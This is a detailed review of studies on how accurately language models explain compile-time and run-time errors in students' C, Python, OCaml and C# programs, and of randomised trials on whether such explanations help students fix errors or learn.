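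The team had GPT-4.1 explain 40,000 errors that students made in introductory C courses at an Australian university. The prompt contained the program, the error message, the values of variables and the call stack, which lists the function calls in progress. The team asked for a plain restatement of the message, possible causes and hints, but no solution in code. They then trained three open models on the explanations. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

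Four experienced teachers rated explanations of 100 other errors, half of them compile-time and half run-time, without knowing which model had produced which explanation.

| Model | Correct, before training | Correct, after | Nothing wrong or irrelevant, before | Nothing wrong or irrelevant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 89% | 61% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 88% | 45% | 78% |
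| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 92% | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 (not trained further) | 92% | | 90% | |

All the models received the same prompt, so the two small models improved because of the training. With 100 errors, the difference between 89% and 92% is too small to tell whether Qwen3-4B or GPT-4.1 is more often correct. The teachers still preferred GPT-4.1 overall, and ranked its explanation above the trained Qwen3-4B's about two times out of three. They preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in 70% of comparisons for compile-time errors, but only 58% for run-time errors.

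A small model trained on another model's explanations also learns from the wrong ones. If GPT-4.1 was right as often on the training examples as in the test, about 8% of the explanations used for training were wrong. All the programming errors came from one university, so the trained models might do worse in another course. The team did not test whether students learned more from the trained models.

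The training is cheap enough for a university. Lee Solano and colleagues used a single graphics processor and a method that compresses the model and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They hope that models of this size could eventually run in a student's browser or editor, so that the code would never leave the student's computer.

Courses that can run a somewhat larger model may not need to train one. Qwen3-32B was correct as often as GPT-4.1 without further training, and training did not raise its score. The team suggests that it could also replace GPT-4.1 in writing the explanations used to train smaller models. A university could then train a small model without sending students' code to a company.

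## Error rates in later models and on students' own code

The Codex study used short programs that the researchers had written. In *dcc --help* (2023), Andrew Taylor and three colleagues examined errors that students made in their coursework. They connected GPT-3.5 to the C compiler used in introductory courses at the University of New South Wales, recorded its explanations for ten weeks, and reviewed 400 of them.

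### How the tool produces an explanation

The Debugging C Compiler (DCC) is a compiler for beginners that detects many mistakes other C compilers miss. Taylor and colleagues describe a short program that creates an array called `numbers` with room for ten values, fills it with a loop on line 3, and prints `numbers[0]` with `printf` on line 6. The array's positions are numbered 0 to 9, but the loop starts at 1, so `numbers[0]` never receives a value. GCC, a widely used compiler, accepts the program, which then prints 0 without any warning. DCC builds extra checks into the program, which stop it at line 6 with a run-time error about an uninitialised variable.

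A student who doesn't understand the message can type `dcc --help`. The tool then sends GPT-3.5 a prompt that the student doesn't see. The prompt begins with instructions to act as a tutor, not to fix the program and not to provide code. The tool then adds the student's program, DCC's message and the line number. For run-time errors, it also adds the values of the variables when the program stopped. The prompt ends by repeating the instruction not to write code. Because the tool includes the program automatically, students can't forget to include their code, the omission that harmed results most in Widjojo and Treude's experiment.

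For the program above, GPT-3.5 correctly explained that `numbers[0]` had no value when the program tried to print it, and recommended adding `numbers[0] = 0;` before that line. This removes the error, but the explanation doesn't mention that the loop starts at 1, which is probably the real mistake. It also includes code, even though the prompt prohibits this twice.

Of the 2,565 students in the courses, 93% used the tool at least once. They requested 64,119 explanations, 49,866 for compile-time errors and 14,253 for run-time errors. Weekly use grew from 1,032 explanations in the first week to more than 9,700 in the last. OpenAI charged 104 US dollars for all the explanations, about a sixth of a cent each. Students requested 47% of them between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when few teaching staff were available to ask about a doubtful answer.

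### The review of 400 explanations

Taylor and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 explanations for each type of error. The four reviewers were three of the authors, all experienced teachers of introductory programming, and a student researcher who had taught it for two years. They judged 15 other explanations together to agree on how to apply the criteria, then each rated 100 from the sample. All four also rated the same 40 explanations, and their agreement was measured by Light's kappa, the average of the kappas for each pair of raters.

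| Share of explanations | Compile-time errors | Run-time errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptually accurate | 90% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Guidance correct and able to solve the problem | 93% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Free of inaccuracy | 78% | 53% | 0.45 |
| Relevant to the error | 92% | 75% | 0.45 |
| Complete | 72% | 39% | 0.43 |
| Contains a solution in code | 48% | 49% | 0.73 |
| As good as a tutor's | 72% | 45% | 0.45 |

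The reviewers agreed most on whether an explanation contained code, which takes little judgement. They agreed least on completeness, so the 39% for run-time errors is less reliable than the 66% for correct guidance, and stricter teachers could easily have produced a different figure.

Later papers tend to repeat only the top row. For instance, Lee Solano and colleagues summarise the study as showing that GPT-3.5 could explain 90% of compile-time errors and 75% of run-time errors. But an explanation can be broadly right and still get a detail wrong, and the reviewers found at least one inaccuracy in 22% of the compile-time explanations and 47% of the run-time ones.

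The rows also show that an explanation can describe a problem accurately but give advice that would not solve it. This happened in at least 9% of the explanations of run-time errors, where the share with an accurate concept is nine points higher than the share with correct guidance.

About half of the explanations contained code that the reviewers considered too much help. Taylor and colleagues could not say why GPT-3.5 disregarded the instruction. They thought it did no harm to students' learning, but they had not yet studied how students used the explanations. They suggested that the tool could delete blocks of code before displaying the output, which would be easy but might leave sentences that refer to code the student can't see.

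### Why run-time errors are harder

Taylor and colleagues attribute the lower scores for run-time errors to the need for extra context. The prompt contains the program's full text, which is where a compile-time error lies, but a run-time error also depends on the program's state, meaning the values its variables hold as it runs.

Their prompt did include the values at the moment the program stopped, but finding the cause means working out how the program reached those values. In the example, the mistake is three lines before the `printf` line where DCC stops, in a loop that ran without triggering an error. In such cases, GPT-3.5 often identified the right concept but got a smaller point wrong, sometimes the location of the mistake.

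Many compile-time messages also nearly state the fix, such as one reporting that the compiler expected a semicolon. A message that a program used an uninitialised variable identifies only the problem, which may have several reasonable fixes.

Taylor and colleagues did not test their explanation, which they could have done by removing the values from some prompts. Other differences might also contribute. Only a program that compiles can have a run-time error, so the programs with run-time errors may have been longer on average or come from later, harder exercises.

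### What the rates imply for a whole course

The reviewers rated equal numbers of compile-time and run-time explanations, but students asked for help with compile-time errors far more often. To estimate how many answers in the course contained incorrect guidance, one has to apply each rate to its own type of error:

- Compile-time errors: 7% of 49,866 is about 3,500 answers.
- Run-time errors: 34% of 14,253 is about 4,800 answers.

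The total is about 8,300, or 13% of the tool's answers. Run-time errors account for 22% of its uses but 58% of the answers with incorrect guidance.

This estimate is extrapolated from a sample, and nobody checked the other 63,719 explanations. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 6,300 and 10,300, and the reviewers' disagreements add further uncertainty. Under a stricter standard that counts any inaccuracy, the same calculation gives about 17,700 explanations, or 28%.

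A simple average of the table's two columns puts incorrect guidance at about 20% of answers. This overestimates the rate for this course, where students used the tool mostly on compile-time errors, and would underestimate it for a course where most failures happen at run time. In the tool's later logs, Lee Solano and colleagues collected about 180,000 compile-time and 50,000 run-time uses between September 2023 and February 2025, much the same mix as in the first ten weeks.

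### Later answers from the same tool

Those logs allow the closest comparison between an older and a newer model on students' error messages. In Lee Solano and colleagues' expert review of 100 errors, the four teachers rated the explanation each student had originally received alongside a new one from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The original explanations came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini.

| Share of explanations | Original answer | GPT-4.1 |
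|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86% | 92% |
| Nothing wrong or irrelevant | 71% | 90% |
| Complete | 68% | 87% |
| Does not give away the full solution | 74% | 82% |

With 100 errors, a six-point difference in correctness could be chance. The gains in the second and third rows are less likely to be chance, although the teachers agreed only moderately on those two criteria. GPT-4.1 also had a newer prompt, which divided the explanation into three parts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the prompt. The original answers lacked this structure and probably stood out, which may have affected their ratings.

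The paper does not report correctness separately for compile-time and run-time errors, so it can't show whether the gap in Taylor and colleagues' review has closed. It does report that 34% of GPT-4.1's explanations of compile-time errors and 30% of its explanations of run-time errors met all eight of the paper's criteria, which suggests a small gap. But the teachers agreed less often than chance would predict on one of those criteria, whether the explanation included a guiding question or statement.

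Newer models do not always give better explanations. Before further training, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models released after GPT-3.5, were correct less often than the tool's original answers. A university that replaces an old commercial model with a small free one could therefore end up with more wrong explanations.

### Fixes for students' errors in OCaml

Most research on error messages uses Python, Java or C, which are common in models' training data. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) tested nine models on OCaml, a much less common language. The programs came from a second-year course at McGill University, where 169 of 320 students agreed to let the researchers analyse their work.

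Fifty of the programs had a syntax error and fifty had a type error. Each program was a single function with one error. Both are compile-time errors, since OCaml works out the type of every expression, such as a whole number or a piece of text, before the program runs and refuses to compile if two types conflict. The researchers gave each model the program and the compiler's message, asked for a repaired version, and repeated this five times.

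They gave the top grade, "Mastery", only to repairs that worked and made no unnecessary changes. A repair that compiled but added a needless function or reformatted the code received the second grade. In the table, "clean fix" counts only the top grade, and "any fix" counts both.

| Model | Syntax: clean fix | Syntax: any fix | Type: clean fix | Type: any fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82% | 86% | 80% | 86% |
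| GPT-4o | 81% | 90% | 76% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 84% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 70% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 51% | 41% | 44% |

Which model does best on syntax errors depends on whether needless changes count against a repair. Such changes matter more for students than for professionals, because a student given a rewritten function may not be able to find the one change that fixed the error. With only 50 programs of each kind, the differences among the top three models are too small to rank them, but the gap between those models and the smallest ones is much larger than chance would explain.

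The models' remaining answers failed in different ways. For syntax errors, about 10% of o3-mini's answers could not be graded because they had unchanged code, no code, garbled text or another language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no such answers, but in 14% of its answers it found the error and then failed to fix it or introduced another. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of clean fixes by 4.4 percentage points for syntax errors and 2.2 for type errors.

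These rates are lenient in that Zhang and colleagues checked whether the original type of error was gone but, as they acknowledge, did not penalise new errors that a repair introduced. They also measured only fixes, not explanations.

The study appeared in February 2026, but it tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger ones since.

### Explanations that begin with the right line

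*Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) reports high rates for explanations from FLAME, a system that Liu, Wang and colleagues built at Beihang University in Beijing. Its main task is to find the faulty lines in a student's program. It gives three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) the program, the exercise, a failed test and, where one exists, a similar program that passed. Each model returns a copy of the program with a comment on every line it considers faulty. FLAME collects two copies from each model, combines them by a weighted vote, and ranks the lines.

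The researchers tested FLAME on 1,500 short C programs from a data structures course and 432 larger projects from a course on compilers. At least one faulty line was among FLAME's top five for 84.6% of the short programs and 66.0% of the projects. One author then checked a sample of the explanations and found 59 of 65 correct for the short programs (91%) and 52 of 55 for the projects (95%).

That sample left out every program where none of FLAME's top five lines was faulty. Multiplying the two rates suggests that FLAME would give a student both a faulty line and a correct explanation for roughly 77% of the short programs and 62% of the projects. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because FLAME sometimes diagnosed a fault correctly but attached the comment to the wrong line.

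FLAME's results bear on error messages only indirectly, because it covers faulty assignments of every kind, including many that run to the end and give a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a program that tests whether a number is prime loops while `i * i < n` instead of `i * i <= n`, so it reports that 9 is prime and produces no error message. FLAME uses the compiler's messages only when a program fails to compile, and the paper doesn't report those cases separately. The study shows that models from early 2025 could often correctly explain the faults they found in real students' code, but it doesn't give a rate for either compile-time or run-time errors.

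Taylor and colleagues noticed that some explanations blamed the wrong line. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to identify faulty lines by number instead of with comments in the code, the share of short programs with a faulty line ranked first fell from 62.7% to 15.8%. Some explanations may therefore give the wrong line number because the model miscounted, even when the diagnosis is right.

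### What studies from 2026 measured

No published study appears to report how often models released in 2026 correctly explain or fix compile-time and run-time errors in students' programs. The rates above shouldn't be used as estimates for 2026 models, since they come from older models that have been replaced.

Some papers from 2026 don't fill the gap because they use older models. Moraru and colleagues' study of rewritten Python messages, published in August 2026, used messages from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. It measured how people debugged and what they thought of the messages, but didn't report how many were accurate. The conference version of Lee Solano and colleagues' work, *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Models as a Viable Alternative to Proprietary LLMs*, also from 2026, describes the same three small and medium-sized models from 2024 and 2025.

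*PyMETA* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a current measurement. It tests whether models can name the error in a program. The researchers collected 48,646 Python submissions from 579 learners at Circle Cat, a non-profit that teaches software engineering to Chinese-speaking women. They labelled each submission with the first thing that happened when it ran: one of 12 categories of Python error, a logic error (a failed test without an error message), or no error.

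Each model received the exercise, a correct solution and the learner's program, but not the error message, and had to choose the label. The researchers gave older and newer models the same prompt and the same 4,865 programs.

| Model | Correct label | Wrongly labelled "logic error" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 18% |
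| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 4% |

The last column covers programs that did not have a logic error, and is an average over the 13 other labels. It explains much of the improvement. Older models tended to judge whether a program's logic was sound and overlook that it would not run. One learner had typed a full-width colon, a character from Chinese keyboards that Python doesn't accept. The model ignored it and criticised the order of the conditions in a leap-year calculation.

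A tool for explaining error messages would rarely make that mistake, because the message already includes the type of error. The test also doesn't require an explanation or a fix, and nearly half of the submissions in the full collection had no error. So the 94% is evidence that recent models read students' code much more accurately than GPT-3.5 did, but it doesn't measure how often they would explain error messages correctly.

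Some of the improvement might come from models having seen the data, since Tang and colleagues released it publicly before three of the four newest models finished training. GPT-5.5, which scored highest, finished training before the release, so prior exposure can't explain its result. The test is also limited because its 4,865 programs are attempts at only nine exercises.

Recent models did worse when they had to list every error in a program. For 97 submissions, experts repaired one error at a time and ran the program again after each repair, which revealed 1.93 errors per program on average. The four newest models gave exactly the right set of errors for only 43% to 48% of the programs. The researchers had selected the programs for their difficulty, and a different first repair could have revealed different later errors. But the result matters for students whose first error hides others,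 like the one who submitted 31 versions of a Java method.

The models also tended to report problems that the experts did not find. Each of the newest models listed a logic error for 21 to 26 of the 45 programs that had none. None of them made this mistake on the same programs when the prompt allowed only one answer. Asking a model to describe everything wrong with a program may therefore produce more false alarms than asking about the error in the message, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

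Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* that models such as Gemini 3 Flash can answer 170 questions from real students better than a typical educator. This evidence is less direct because the questions were not specifically about error messages. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers still recommend that a teacher stay involved because false answers remain a risk.

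*Generative Compilation* (2026) tested models on errors in their own code. On average, 65.9% of their programs failed to compile at first, and 20.7% still failed after the models had received the compiler's messages and tried again. The tasks included translating programs and using recently changed software libraries, and the averages include a small model as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. These results therefore don't show how often a current model would fail to fix a beginner's missing bracket.

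### Why the rates do not form a trend line

The best-known figures for correct explanations are 48% for Codex in 2022, 90% for GPT-3.5 on compile-time errors in 2023, and 92% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. These figures come from different tests, so the small rise after 2023 may not mean that progress almost stopped. On the one test that stayed the same, GPT-3.5 chose the correct label 40% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 94% of the time, though that test measures a different skill.

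The standard of correctness can change a rate by more than a new model does. Taylor and colleagues' reviewers judged the same 200 compile-time explanations by several standards, with results from 93% with correct guidance to 72% complete. For run-time errors, the results ranged from 75% conceptually accurate to 39% complete. Some studies don't report a share. Salmon and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 had not seen the error message, it gave two to three useful explanations for every misleading one, a ratio that can't be converted directly into any of these measures.

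It also matters who judges accuracy. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how well models locate faults in novices' programs, five of the ten people who rated the explanations for technical accuracy had one year of programming experience. Their opinion is valuable on whether an explanation is readable, but they may well miss a false statement that a teacher would notice.

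The programming language matters too. Type conflicts are compile-time errors in OCaml but run-time errors in Python, and C has memory errors that beginners in Python rarely see.

Testing on invented programs can also raise the rate of correct answers, as Widjojo and Treude's results suggested. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) tested models on C++ examples of typical beginners' mistakes, such as freeing the same memory twice, and every model diagnosed these well.

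Results can differ widely even for the same model and programming language. Zhang and colleagues cite a 94% repair rate for RING, a tool that uses Codex and worked examples to fix Python syntax errors. In Leinonen and colleagues' study, 47% of Codex's fixes were correct. The two studies used different prompts and programs, and Leinonen and colleagues deliberately chose hard error messages.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, and newer and larger models generally do better in them. These comparisons don't show how often a particular model will be wrong in a particular course, but a department could estimate that by repeating Taylor and colleagues' review with its own students' errors and its current model. With 200 explanations of each type, the margin of error would be about four percentage points for a rate near 93% and seven for one near 66%.

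## Whether students fix errors faster or learn more

A correct explanation helps only if a student reads it, understands it and then changes the right part of the program. To test this, researchers have compared students who saw a model's messages with students who saw the standard ones. Some trials measured how quickly students fixed the current error, and others measured whether they finished the exercise. In a few, researchers then removed the help to see whether students had learned anything. The largest trial found that the model's messages clearly helped students fix the current error. Results from smaller trials are mixed, and there is little evidence that students do better once the help is removed.

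### Repairing the error on the screen

*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 8,762 students from 146 countries in a free online Python course. Some students saw Python's standard error messages. Others saw messages enhanced in ways earlier researchers had proposed, messages that drew on the course's discussion forum, or messages that OpenAI's GPT wrote while the students worked.

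Students who received GPT's messages repeated an error on their next attempt 23.1% less often than students who received standard messages, and they resolved an error in 34.8% fewer additional attempts. No other type of message helped as much. The effect did not differ significantly between students from different social and economic backgrounds. GPT wrote the messages in real time, so no teacher could check them first, and the results include any harm that wrong messages did.

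Both percentages are relative reductions. In Pettit and colleagues' C++ course, students repeated the error after 13.71% of standard messages. If the same rate applied here, a 23.1% reduction would lower it to 10.5%, or about three fewer repeats in every hundred errors. A student would probably notice the drop in attempts more, since someone who would have needed three more attempts would need about two.

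In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker timed students instead, and the results were much less favourable. They gave 106 students from an introductory course six faulty C programs to repair. For each program, a student saw either the compiler's message, a message written by an expert, or an explanation from GPT-4.

Although GPT-4's fixes were all correct, students were faster with its explanation than with the compiler's message on only one of the six programs, and were slower on another. They were significantly faster with the handwritten messages than with GPT-4's on four programs.

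The success of the handwritten messages shows that students could work faster on these programs when they had a good enough message. Wrong advice can't explain GPT-4's poor results, so something about how it presented correct advice must have held students back. But the comparison favors the experts, who wrote each message for a known error in a known program. No teacher could do that for every submission in a course.

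Moraru and colleagues tested a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 103 people who had some Python experience, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used an eight-question test and years of experience to divide the participants into 38 with lower skill and 65 with higher skill. Each person then had three attempts to fix one program, which meant removing the error and passing a set of hidden tests.

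Participants saw one of three messages: Python's own, a rewrite of about 25 words that hinted at the fix, or a rewrite of three to five sentences that also suggested what the programmer had been trying to do. One of the four programs calls `maximum(self.scores)`, but Python's function for finding the largest value is `max`.

| Participants who repaired the program | Python's message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
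|---|---|---|---|
| Lower skill | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| Higher skill | 15 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 19 of 21 |
| Everyone | 21 of 35 (60%) | 25 of 35 (71%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |

More people succeeded with the rewrites, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With only 35 people in each group, the true effect of the short rewrite could be anywhere from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of more than 30. A trial would need about 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 72%. This study is therefore not evidence that rewritten messages don't help people repair programs.

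The results for individual programs are weaker still, because each combination of program, message and skill level had only three to six people. One suggestive result comes from the program that people found hardest, where Python's message pointed at a line that did not contain the mistake and the rewrites identified the right line. Among higher-skilled participants, 2 of 6 fixed the program with Python's message and 9 of 11 with a rewrite. Among lower-skilled participants, the success rate was the same with Python's message (1 of 3) as with a rewrite (2 of 6). A model may help most when the standard message gives the wrong location, but perhaps only people who already read code fairly well can use the correction.

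The times are hard to interpret. Successful participants took an average of 416 seconds with Python's message, 325 with the short rewrite and 424 with the longer one, but times varied enormously within each group. The averages also exclude everyone who failed, so a message that helps a slow participant succeed instead of giving up raises the average time.

### Finishing the exercise

Students who fix a compiler error faster may still not finish the exercise, since logic errors may remain. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, followed 257 students through 141 optional exercises in a first-semester C# course at a European university. When a program failed to compile, 129 randomly assigned students received a GPT-4 hint along with the compiler's message, and the other 128 received only the compiler's message. Hints were available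 in the first half of each of the 14 modules (72 exercises in total) and switched off in the second half (69 exercises).

Each hint had three parts. When the compiler reported "; expected", for instance, GPT-4 first explained that the line `int a = 2*b` was missing a semicolon, then recommended adding one at the end, and finally reminded the student that every statement in C# must end with a semicolon. The hints did not include corrected code, but a recommendation like this one describes the complete fix in words.

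While hints were available, students who received them had final scores 2.9 percentage points higher. If the hints had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. The share of exercises on which these students made seven or more submissions without finding a solution was 2.5 points lower. For a student who scored zero on the pre-test, that would be a drop from about 8.6% to 6.1%. The share of exercises solved was 2.8 points higher, which was not quite statistically significant, and the number of submissions per exercise did not change significantly.

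These effects are small, but the hints had few opportunities to help. Fewer than 10% of submissions in such a course fail to compile, according to figures that Zhou and colleagues cite. Students received no hint for the other submissions, so even a good explanation of a missing semicolon could only slightly improve the average score for an exercise.

On hard exercises, the hints raised final scores by 5.9 percentage points, but the reduction in long struggles was not significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can't identify a student's underlying misconception from the code, that its advice may be too general for complex tasks, or that more text overloads a student who is already struggling. But the estimated reduction was 8 percentage points, about three times as large as for all exercises. It wasn't significant because the estimate was much less precise, so the hints may well have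 reduced long struggles on hard exercises too.

A different kind of hint had less encouraging results. In *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (2024), Kimmel, Gipson and colleagues connected GPT-4 to Athene, the system that marks programming exercises at Abilene Christian University. For one optional exercise on finding a number's prime factors, students received a hint after every submission, whether the program had failed to compile, crashed or given a wrong answer.

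The 42 students averaged 6.4 submissions, significantly more than in any of the previous ten years, although the researchers had expected fewer. This was not a randomised trial, and classes from different years may differ in many ways. Students could also compile at home, so Athene recorded only some of their attempts. The rise isn't necessarily a bad sign, either. One student complained, "It only gave me feedback when I submitted code", so students may have submitted more often to get another hint.

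Still, the hints were probably not very useful. The prompt included the student's code but not the compiler's message or the test results, and it prohibited direct instructions for fixing the code. In one published example, GPT-4 identified a missing opening parenthesis in the output, then wrote as if to a teacher: "Ask the student to review the output formatting of their code."

Two studies from 2026 are more positive. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* followed 215 students through 17 Python labs and 6,693 submissions. After an incorrect submission, students received at random a written hint, a model-generated test that their program was supposed to fail, or no help from a model. Students with written hints completed more exercises and reached correct solutions faster. The effect of the tests depended on whether they were valid. *The Effects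 of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* compared three kinds of feedback from a model with the compiler's output alone. Students reached correct solutions faster with each kind, though the benefit varied between students and between parts of the course.

These studies are good evidence that a model can help students complete exercises. They are weaker evidence about its help with error messages, because the help also covered logic errors, where almost any relevant hint could be an improvement.

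By contrast, *Enhancing Self-Efficacy in Computer Science Education* (van Melis, 2025) compared GPT-4o's error messages with standard messages that were already good, from Slowparse, a Mozilla tool meant to produce readable ones. High-school students in the Netherlands, aged 16 and over, saw one type or the other during about half an hour of exercises in HTML, the language of web pages. The analysis included 32 of the 67 students who took part. The type of message had no significant effect on their confidence or their success with the exercises.

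With 32 students, the study could have detected only a very large effect. But van Melis plausibly attributes the result to the comparison group already having clear messages and the exercise platform already being helpful. Recent versions of Python also have clearer messages, so the same may apply to them.

### What students think of the messages

Students' opinions of these messages are often more positive than their results. In Moraru and colleagues' trial, participants thought the short rewrite had simpler vocabulary, better sentence structure and a less authoritative tone than Python's message, and that it took less mental effort. The higher-skilled participants thought the longer rewrite was wordier than Python's message.

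Moraru and colleagues conclude that explanations that feel better do not necessarily make people better at debugging. That is a sensible warning, but their data can't show that the rewrites failed to help. Each participant either repaired the program or did not, and that yes-or-no result contains much less information than several ratings on a scale. A trial of this size could therefore detect a moderate improvement in ratings but miss a real improvement in repairs.

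Students gave more mixed answers in the survey from Kimmel and colleagues' study. Of the 33 who replied, 23 wanted help from the model on other assignments, but only 7 thought the exercise had taken less time than usual. Fourteen said they had learned more, 16 said it made no difference and 3 said they had learned less. In a follow-up with nine students, eight called the feedback vague. One student had been told to check a loop when the program contained two.

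Students also rated hints from GPT-3.5 well in an experiment by Pankiewicz and Baker (2023), *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*. A course could reasonably consider such ratings, since a student who finds messages less intimidating may be more willing to keep going. In Santos and Becker's study, students preferred the handwritten messages and also worked faster with them.

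### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. The table shows the randomised comparisons that dealt specifically with error messages.

| Trial | Code that students repaired | Language | Main measure | Result with the model's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Their own | Python | Repeated errors and further attempts | Clearly better |
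| Santos and Becker | Supplied | C | Time | Faster on one program, slower on another |
| Zhou and colleagues | Their own | C# | Scores and long struggles | Slightly better |
| Moraru and colleagues | Supplied | Python | Repair within three attempts | No clear difference |
| van Melis | Their own and supplied | HTML | Confidence and success | No clear difference |

The two best-known results may conflict largely because they use different measures. Suppose a student with the compiler's message makes three guesses, each taking 20 seconds, and the third works. Another student spends 45 seconds reading a model's explanation, then 15 seconds fixing the program on the first attempt. Both take a minute, but the second student makes one attempt instead of three. A model's messages could therefore reduce attempts, as Wang and colleagues found, without saving time, as Santos and Becker found for most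 of their programs.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how students use the minute. Reading about an error seems more useful than guessing if the explanation is right, but a student who only wants to finish the exercise may see no benefit.

Students in Zhou and colleagues' course also had to wait about 20 seconds for GPT-4 to produce a hint. The researchers subtracted this delay from the time students spent on each exercise, which is fair for comparing how students worked but makes the tool seem faster than it was for them. Even after the subtraction, the average saving was 33 seconds per exercise and not significant. Newer models may respond faster, which would shorten the wait without changing the explanations.

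Moraru and colleagues' trial is the most direct test of whether the extra reading time of a longer message matters. Almost the same share of people repaired the program with the short rewrite (71%) as with the longer one (73%). People took about 100 seconds longer on average with the longer rewrite, but this difference could easily be due to chance. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* reports that more detailed guidance did not necessarily improve short-term performance, but that general feedback had weaker effects than more constrained formats. These results and the complaints about vague hints in Kimmel and colleagues' study suggest that a message should be specific to the student's program, and that extra length is useful only if it adds something specific.

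The order of an explanation's content might also matter. A model often begins by repeating the compiler's text, which the student has just failed to understand. Rereading it takes time, which would worsen the model's results in a timed experiment but not in one that counts attempts. Some students may also stop reading before they reach anything new.

This explanation is plausible but largely untested. GPT-4's hint about the semicolon began with the compiler's message, but students in that trial still benefited from the hints overall. Both of the rewrites that Moraru and colleagues tested opened with the type of error and the line number, so comparing them can't show whether a different opening would have worked better. A researcher could easily test this by giving all students the same error explanation but removing its first sentence for half of them.

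The experimental setting is another possible cause. Students in a course mostly repair their own programs, so they know what each line is supposed to do. In an experiment with supplied programs, they first have to understand someone else's code, which may take so long that a better message makes little difference to the total time. However, Santos and Becker's students did work faster with handwritten messages on the same supplied programs, so the setting can't fully explain GPT-4's results. Using real classes also didn't guarantee a benefit in the studies by Kimmel and colleagues and by van Melis.

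There is even less evidence about the effect of the programming language. Two Python studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Moraru and colleagues, reached different results. The studies in C, C# and HTML differed in their students, models and measures as well as in language. The language could still matter indirectly, because some languages have more cryptic error messages, which leave a model more room for improvement.

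Finally, some of the trials may not disagree. Moraru and colleagues' participants repaired more programs with the rewrites, a result in the same direction as that of Wang and colleagues' much larger trial, and neither Moraru's study nor van Melis's could have reliably detected a moderate benefit. Santos and Becker's result is harder to reconcile with the favourable ones, because their experiment was sensitive enough to detect the advantage of handwritten messages. The most likely explanation seems to be that some trials counted attempts while others measured time, though nobody has tested this by recording both for the same students and messages.

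### Learning to fix the next error

Wang and colleagues' two main figures measure what students did while they could see GPT's message. A student who followed its instructions without understanding them would improve both figures. To find out whether students learned anything, researchers have to observe them later, when they meet a similar error without the model's help.

Zhou and colleagues did this by switching the hints off halfway through each module. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between students who had been receiving hints and those who had not. The last column gives the range of true differences compatible with the results after the hints stopped, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

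| Difference between the groups | With hints on | With hints off | Plausible range with hints off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | +2.9 | +1.6 | −2.1 to +5.3 |
| Exercises solved | +2.8 | +1.6 | −1.5 to +4.7 |
| Long unsuccessful struggles | −2.5 | +1.9 | −1.0 to +4.8 |

None of the three differences was significant once the hints were off. The benefit for long struggles seems to have disappeared, since the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. For scores and solved exercises, the data are compatible with no benefit or with one as large as before, so a lasting effect is possible but unproven.

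One significant difference remained. On hard exercises without hints, students who had received hints earlier were less likely to take an unusually long time. But the researchers made 16 comparisons for the exercises without hints, so one significant result would be unsurprising even if the hints had no lasting effect.

Pankiewicz and Baker's *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (2024) reports more hopeful results. It also concerns GPT-4 hints that were available only for the first half of each module, and it examines the six most common types of compile-time error separately. Results were mixed while the hints were available, but after they were turned off, students who had received them did better than the other group on five of the six types.

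This result may be compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result. Pankiewicz and Baker studied how students handled particular compile-time errors, while Zhou and colleagues studied whole exercises, in which such errors are a minor part. A student could get better at finding missing semicolons and still fail as many exercises because of faulty logic. The two papers share two authors and may draw on the same students, so they should not count as independent evidence.

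The earlier experiment by Pankiewicz and Baker, with GPT-3.5, had mixed results after the hints were removed. Students who had received hints solved exercises faster than the comparison group, which might be a sign of learning. But at first they were less likely to submit a correct solution, and they caught up only after about seven attempts. Students used to getting a hint after each failure may submit sooner and check their own work less.

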